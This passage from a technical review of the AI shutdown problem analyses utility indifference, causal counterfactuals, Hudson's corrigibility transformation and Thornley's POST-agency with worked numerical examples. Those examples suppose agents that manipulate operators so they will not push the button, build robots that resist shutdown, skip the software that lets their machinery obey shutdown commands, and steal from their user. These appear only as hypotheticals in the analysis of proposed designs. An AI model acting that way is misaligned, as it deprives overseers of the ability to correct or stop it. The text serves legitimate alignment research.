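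An honest policy decides about the button without regard to the resources, for instance by tossing a coin. The agent then has 5.5 units on average in both branches and scores 5.5. But it can do better by pressing the button only when it has 10 units. The branch with a press is then worth 10, and the branch without one is worth 5, the average of 1 to 9. The score is

1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 5 = 7.5

The agent still gets 10 units one time in ten and makes 5.5 objects on average, but the formula weights the 10-unit case as if it happened half the time. The only way Taylor knew to prevent this was to replace the conditions B and ¬B with do(B) and do(¬B). Setting the button from outside gives no information about the resources, so both branches are worth 5.5 whatever the agent's plan for pressing the button.

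Armstrong replied that her formula was not his proposal. In his version, the agent receives the correction when the button is pressed, and by then it knows how many units it has. The correction makes a press worth the same as no press for each number of units separately, so the agent gains nothing from choosing when to press.

### The sleeping agent

In Taylor's next example, the agent no longer has that knowledge. It builds a helper and then sleeps for the rest of the game, unable to see what happens. The helper receives 1 to 10 units of resources, which are useful only for making paperclips. It can press a button that switches the sleeping agent's goal to staples, and it can make 42 staples without using any resources.

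If the helper never presses the button and makes paperclips, the agent expects 5.5. Now suppose that the agent builds a helper that presses the button when it has 5 units or fewer. No press then means 6 to 10 units, or 8 paperclips on average, and a press means 42 staples. The correction after a press is 8 − 42, so the agent expects

1/2 × 8 + 1/2 × (42 + 8 − 42) = 8

The 42 cancels out, and the number of staples makes no difference. The agent counts the good half of the cases twice, and it gains 2.5 points by having the helper press the button in the bad half.

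Armstrong answered that he had been sloppy with his definitions. In his intended version, a press starts a process that changes the agent's utility function, and this process has a small chance of failing. Let X be the event that the change would go through after a press. As he set it out in *Indifference utility functions*, the agent keeps U_a unless B and X both happen, in which case it gets U_b plus

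C = E[U_a | B, ¬X] − E[U_b | B, X]

The correction now compares a press that fails with a press that works. Taylor had been comparing a press with no press. The helper presses only when it has 1 to 5 units, so if the change fails it makes 3 paperclips on average. The correction is 3 − 42, a press is worth 42 + 3 − 42 = 3, and the agent expects

1/2 × 8 + 1/2 × 3 = 5.5

This is what it would get if the helper never pressed the button, so the advantage is gone. In another reader's simpler version of the definition, someone flips a coin after a press. The coin lands heads one time in a billion, and the agent's goal changes unless it does. The agent plans on the assumption that the coin will land heads.

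Taylor then translated the definition into her own notation to see why it worked. When B and X both happen, the two U_b terms cancel in expectation and leave E[U_a | B, ¬X]. When nobody presses the button, the agent simply gets U_a. Putting the two cases together, and neglecting the tiny chance that a press fails, the sleeping agent maximizes

P(¬B) · E[U_a | ¬B, ¬X] + P(B) · E[U_a | B, ¬X] = E[U_a | ¬X]

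So the agent maximizes U_a and acts as if the button could not work. Nothing else in the world influences X, so E[U_a | ¬X] equals E[U_a | do(¬X)]. Armstrong's clarified proposal therefore avoids gerrymandering because it already contains a causal counterfactual, which is the reason Taylor had given at the start. The quantum trigger in his 2010 scheme gave the same protection. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong, 2017) treats indifference as a class of methods for controlling an agent through its rewards.

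The translation also brought the two approaches close together. The causal version of Olah and Taylor's rule maximizes

q(¬B) · E[U_a | do(π), do(¬B)] + q(B) · E[U_b | do(π), do(B)]

where the weights are the real probabilities of no press and a press under the agent's own policy. Setting q(B) to 0 gives something very near to Armstrong's agent while it sleeps. A small difference remains in what the two agents act as if they believed: with q(B) at 0 the agent expects something to keep the button from being pressed, and Armstrong's agent expects the press to have no effect.

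## Two problems with the causal form of utility indifference

Armstrong's clarified proposal and the causal version of Olah and Taylor's rule both rely on do(B), because Taylor knew no other way to stop an agent from gerrymandering probability. In *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, she argued that do(B) creates its own problems. To cover both approaches, she used a single design in which a physical device sets the button from outside.

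### A hidden die

People can press the button only at one moment, t. A hidden three-sided die determines how the button behaves. With a very small probability ε, the die shows a, and an invisible mechanism holds the button up even if someone pushes it. With the same probability, it shows b, and a mechanism pulls the button down even if nobody touches it. Otherwise it shows ∅, and the button works normally. The agent can see whether the button goes down but not what the die shows.

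If X is the result of the roll, the agent's utility is

U = q[X = a]U_a + (1 − q)[X = b]U_b

A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false, and q is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If ε is one in a million, the agent cares about only two worlds in a million. In those two, the die sets the button without regard to anything else that is going on, just as do(B) would. The expected utility is therefore roughly

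ε(q · E[U_a | do(¬B)] + (1 − q) · E[U_b | do(B)])

The ε in front makes no difference to the agent's choices, because it multiplies the score of every option.

Setting q very close to 1 gives a variant of utility indifference. The rule that factors out the button requires q to match the real probabilities under the agent's own policy, which again requires a fixed point. Taylor wrote that q should then be the probability of a press, but this looks like a slip, because q multiplies U_a and so has to be the probability that nobody presses.

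With q at 1/2, the agent maximizes the average of U_a and U_b until t, then looks at the button. If the button is down, the die can't have shown a, so only b-worlds still count and the agent maximizes U_b. If the button is up, it maximizes U_a. Because the agent knows it will learn which function applies, it gathers resources beforehand and puts off important decisions until after t. It has no reason to press or guard the button, since force applied to the button has no effect in the worlds it cares about. In nearly every real world, the button works normally and people decide whether to press it.

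The agent also prepares for the shutdown button to be pressed. Under Armstrong's correction, the paperclip maker saved one paperclip by skipping the software that would make its machinery obey shutdown commands. The causal form doesn't cancel the −1,000 for a botched shutdown. With q at 1/2 and a safe shutdown worth 10, skipping the software gains half a point and loses 505, so the agent installs it. The benefit of installing it disappears as q approaches 1, and above about 0.999 the agent skips the software again.

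### Bad bets

The agent acts as if the button's position did not depend on whether anyone pushed it. Taylor pointed out that it will therefore accept bets that make sense only on that assumption, and that a nearby agent with more conventional beliefs could offer it such bets.

Suppose the operators push the button 10% of the time. Someone offers the agent a bet on whether the button will match the operators' behaviour, meaning that it goes down if they push it and stays up if they don't. The agent loses 1 unit of electricity if the button matches and wins 10 units if it doesn't. Electricity is equally useful under U_a and U_b, so the agent has no other reason to prefer winning in one case over the other.

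In a-worlds the button stays up, so there is a mismatch whenever the operators push, which is 10% of the time. In b-worlds it goes down, so there is a mismatch the other 90% of the time. The agent weights these figures by q and 1 − q:

| q | Chance of a mismatch, as the agent weights it | Expected gain from the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 4.5 |
| 0.9 (factoring out the button) | 18% | 0.98 |
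| Close to 1 (utility indifference) | 10% | 0.1 |

The agent accepts the bet at every q. The real chance of a mismatch is ε, or one in a million, so the agent almost always loses its unit. Someone who understood the design could repeat the offer until the agent had nothing left.

### Preventing resistance

Taylor credited the other objection to Yudkowsky. The U_a half of the agent's utility counts only worlds where the button stays up even if someone pushes it. In some of those worlds the operators push the button, nothing happens, and they try to stop the agent by other means, such as bombs. The agent therefore looks for a way to prevent this.

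Suppose that the machine makes 100 paperclips if nobody interferes, but only 20 if the operators bomb it after a failed push. With a 10% chance of a push, E[U_a | do(¬B)] is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92. If the machine can give up one paperclip to manipulate the operators into doing nothing after a failed push, the expected value rises to 99. With q at 1/2, manipulation is the better choice unless it loses more than 7 points under U_b.

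The operators would almost never need bombs, because the real button almost always works. But the agent can't see the die, so it has to manipulate the operators in every world to prepare for the rare one where the button fails. Taylor considered telling the operators not to use bombs if the button failed, but thought this brittle and unrealistic.

The objection may be more serious than her post suggests. An agent could keep people from resorting to bombs after a failed push by making sure that nobody wants to push the button in the first place. Even though the agent has no interest in the button itself, this would violate the requirement not to prevent a press, which the design was supposed to meet.

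### Taylor's diagnosis

Taylor traced both problems to the same cause. The agent ignores the worlds where the die shows ∅, which hold nearly all the probability, so it has strange beliefs about how the button relates to what people intend and do. She thought a version of utility indifference with no causal counterfactual, either explicit or simulated by a rare event, would be better, but she was quite unsure whether one exists.

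*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* gives some grounds for her doubt. It concerns bets that, like Taylor's, leave the probability of shutdown unchanged. According to the proof, no agent can coherently and robustly judge such bets sanely and also satisfy a weak condition that seems necessary for being indifferent to shutdown. For example, an agent that sensibly takes long odds on its own shutdown will collect if someone presses the button, so it is no longer indifferent to the press. To stay indifferent, it would have to value the bet the same whether or not someone presses the button. If the result holds as stated, robust indifference in general leads to bad bets, and dropping do(B) wouldn't prevent them.

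### When indifference is safe

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) call Taylor's approach causal indifference and work out when it is safe. Their agent maximizes E[U_a | do(¬B)] + E[U_b | do(B)], which is equivalent to her formula with q = 1/2. Their U_b is 0 if the agent and any subagents shut down, and a large penalty if they don't.

Carey and Everitt count an agent as safe if it is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious. An obedient agent always shuts down on request. An agent ensures vigilance if people request shutdown whenever, on the information they have, they would be better off with it switched off. An agent is cautious if switching it off would leave people no worse off on average than a neutral baseline, which stops it from making itself indispensable. Carey and Everitt proved that an agent with all three properties leaves people at least as well off as the baseline.

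They also proved that causal indifference produces such an agent if the penalty is large enough, some obedient policy exists, and the policies that score best under the formula already ensure vigilance and are cautious. The guarantee for Armstrong's version is weaker and requires more: obedience must still be possible after the request, whatever the agent did before it, because that agent makes no preparations for a shutdown.

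Neither of Taylor's problems contradicts this theorem, because its second condition appears to exclude both. An agent that persuades its operators never to want a shutdown doesn't ensure vigilance, and one that gambles away resources people depend on isn't cautious. Carey and Everitt don't derive that condition from indifference, and they give a case where it fails. An AI can manipulate a person who would prefer to shut it down half the time, and the person might then not ask it to shut down. Manipulation raises the AI's score even with the person's instruction held fixed, so both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate. The person's average utility is then −1/4, worse than if the AI had shut down. This case resembles Yudkowsky's objection but is simpler, because it doesn't need a broken button or bombs.

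Their own remedy is to make the three properties hard constraints and let the agent pursue its goal within them. They acknowledge that vigilance and caution are defined by people's true utility function, and that programmers who had that function could tell the agent to maximize it. They hope that approximations will be enough, such as training agents to explain the consequences of their plans or to prefer reversible actions.

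### Planning as if the goal will last

In 2025, a reader commenting on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* argued that the narrow problem of switching an agent between two goals had already been solved by the version of Armstrong's indifference that calculates the correction when the button is pressed.

In the commenter's example, Bob is walking through London to Tower Bridge and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice carries a transmitter that can change his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. If she presses its button when Bob is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10 to make up for the longer walk. A press never changes his expected reward, so he has no reason to touch the button. The commenter noted that he also won't spend even one second on a route that would leave him closer to both places.

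The comment doesn't discuss bets, but the payment rule implies that Bob will accept some very bad ones. Suppose Alice is 90% likely to press. A driver offers Bob a deal that will save him a minute if his destination stays the same and delay him by half an hour if it changes. Bob accepts, because he gains a minute if Alice doesn't press, and the payment covers the delay if she does. On average, the deal delays him by about 27 minutes.

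Whether Yudkowsky's objection applies depends on how the device estimates Bob's journey to the bridge. If Alice would send someone to block his way when he ignored the signal, and the estimate includes this, Bob can raise his payment by persuading her beforehand to let him pass. The objection doesn't arise in the example as told, because Alice can only press a button. So the claim about the narrow problem is reasonable for a world where nobody reacts to a failed press and nothing has to be prepared for a successful one. The fourth requirement of Soares and colleagues, on successors, concerns such preparation.

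*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives the agent a real choice instead of compensating it for changes to its goal. With every action, the agent also chooses whether to accept or reject any change its operators make to its goal, and rejecting carries no penalty. Its reward is the total value it predicts the action would have under its original goal if it rejected all changes, plus a small bonus δ if it accepts them. The agent cares only about the reward for its current action.

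Suppose a plan is worth 100, and unplugging the off-switch first would reduce its value to 99. If the agent could freely reject changes to its goal, it would have no reason to unplug anything, so the plan keeps its score of 100 and unplugging scores 99. With a bonus of 0.1 for accepting changes, the best choice is to leave the switch alone and accept them, which scores 100.1. Hudson proved that this works for any goal that doesn't value preventing changes for its own sake. Until the first signal to change the goal, the new agent also does as well as the original would, provided the world doesn't otherwise react to which goal the agent has. In a small simulated grid, agents trained this way usually disabled a shutdown tile they were allowed to disable and left the legitimate one working. Agents trained with the other methods tested almost never did both.

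A Hudson agent wouldn't take Taylor's bet, because it correctly predicts that the button goes down when people push it. But it would take a bet on its own goal. Suppose the bet gives it 1 unit of electricity if its goal lasts the week and takes away 100 if the operators change it. The agent accepts, because it evaluates the bet as if it will reject every change. Then it accepts the change and loses 100 units. Hudson's guarantee doesn't rule this out, because the guarantee applies only until the first signal.

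The agent also seems to inherit the problem of resistance. Its prediction covers a future in which it refuses a change, and people may respond to a refusal with bombs. With the numbers used earlier, leaving the operators alone scores 92 and manipulating them scores 99, and the bonus for accepting changes is the same for both. The agent would therefore manipulate its operators and accept their changes. It would still count as corrigible under Hudson's definition, which requires only that its best actions stay the same if legitimate signals could no longer change its goal. Hudson rules out this case by assuming that the agent loses nothing by rejecting a change, but that is hard to guarantee if the people being refused can respond.

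### Preferences between lives of the same length

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, instead asks which assumptions about an agent's preferences create the problem. He proves three theorems. Under some ordinary-looking conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. Agents useful enough to have many preferences will usually have one about the button too. The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to control the button later.

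The argument about useful agents depends on completeness, the condition that, given any two options, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Any small improvement to one option turns exact indifference into a preference. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in a short life or a long one, and always prefers more facts in a life of a given length. The agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairings of a short life with a long one. Armstrong's correction avoids this by making the agent's preferences depend on which options it has, while Thornley drops completeness.

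*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length, where length means the time until shutdown. During training, an agent gets less reward if it keeps choosing the same length, so it learns to choose between lengths at random. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent adds up its expected utility for each possible length and ignores how likely each length is. It gains nothing by making a long life more probable, so it won't spend resources on resisting shutdown. It can have accurate beliefs about its chances of being shut down, because the proposal only requires that those chances not affect its choices.

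Thornley's rule may be the closest thing so far to the solution Taylor wanted, because the agent conditions on when shutdown happens and never supposes that something set the button from outside. Thornley doesn't discuss her two problems, but we can check how his rule handles them. However long the agent expects to run, it still expects the button to go down when people push it and stay up when they don't, so it refuses the bet on a mismatch. The problem of resistance also nearly disappears when the button is reliable. If operators push 10% of the time and the button fails once in a million pushes, an agent still running after t can put the chance that someone pushed at about one in nine million, so manipulating the operators isn't worth giving up one paperclip. If the button failed half the time, the expected loss from bombs would be about 4 paperclips, and manipulation would be worthwhile.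 Thornley's agents are willing to avoid damage, since only a shutdown signal counts as shutdown.

The agent still makes bad bets about when it will be shut down. In one of Thornley's examples, it can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it is still running at the next step. It has a 99% chance of still running if it works honestly and a 1% chance if it steals, so honest work earns $100 on average and theft earns $3. But it steals, because theft earns a dollar more whether the agent is shut down early or keeps running. Hudson objects that choices made this way can depend heavily on very unlikely events. Thornley replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down and retrain it to dislike stealing. That is a good answer for a $2 theft, but it is much weaker if the damage is permanent.

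Giving up the causal counterfactual also brings back gerrymandering. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent can earn an extra $3 late in a long life. If the toss makes the $3 available, the operators will probably shut the agent down before it can earn the money. The agent can build a robot beforehand that will resist shutdown only in that case. Long lives then include the extra $3 more often, so their expected value rises from $2.50 to $3.33. Short lives are worth $2 with or without the robot, so the agent builds it.

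Thornley expects this to cause little trouble in practice, because such commitments cost something and the cheapest ones will usually be easy for people to notice. The gain from the robot is 83 cents and its cost counts twice, once for each length of life, so the agent will build the robot at any price below about 42 cents but not at $1.
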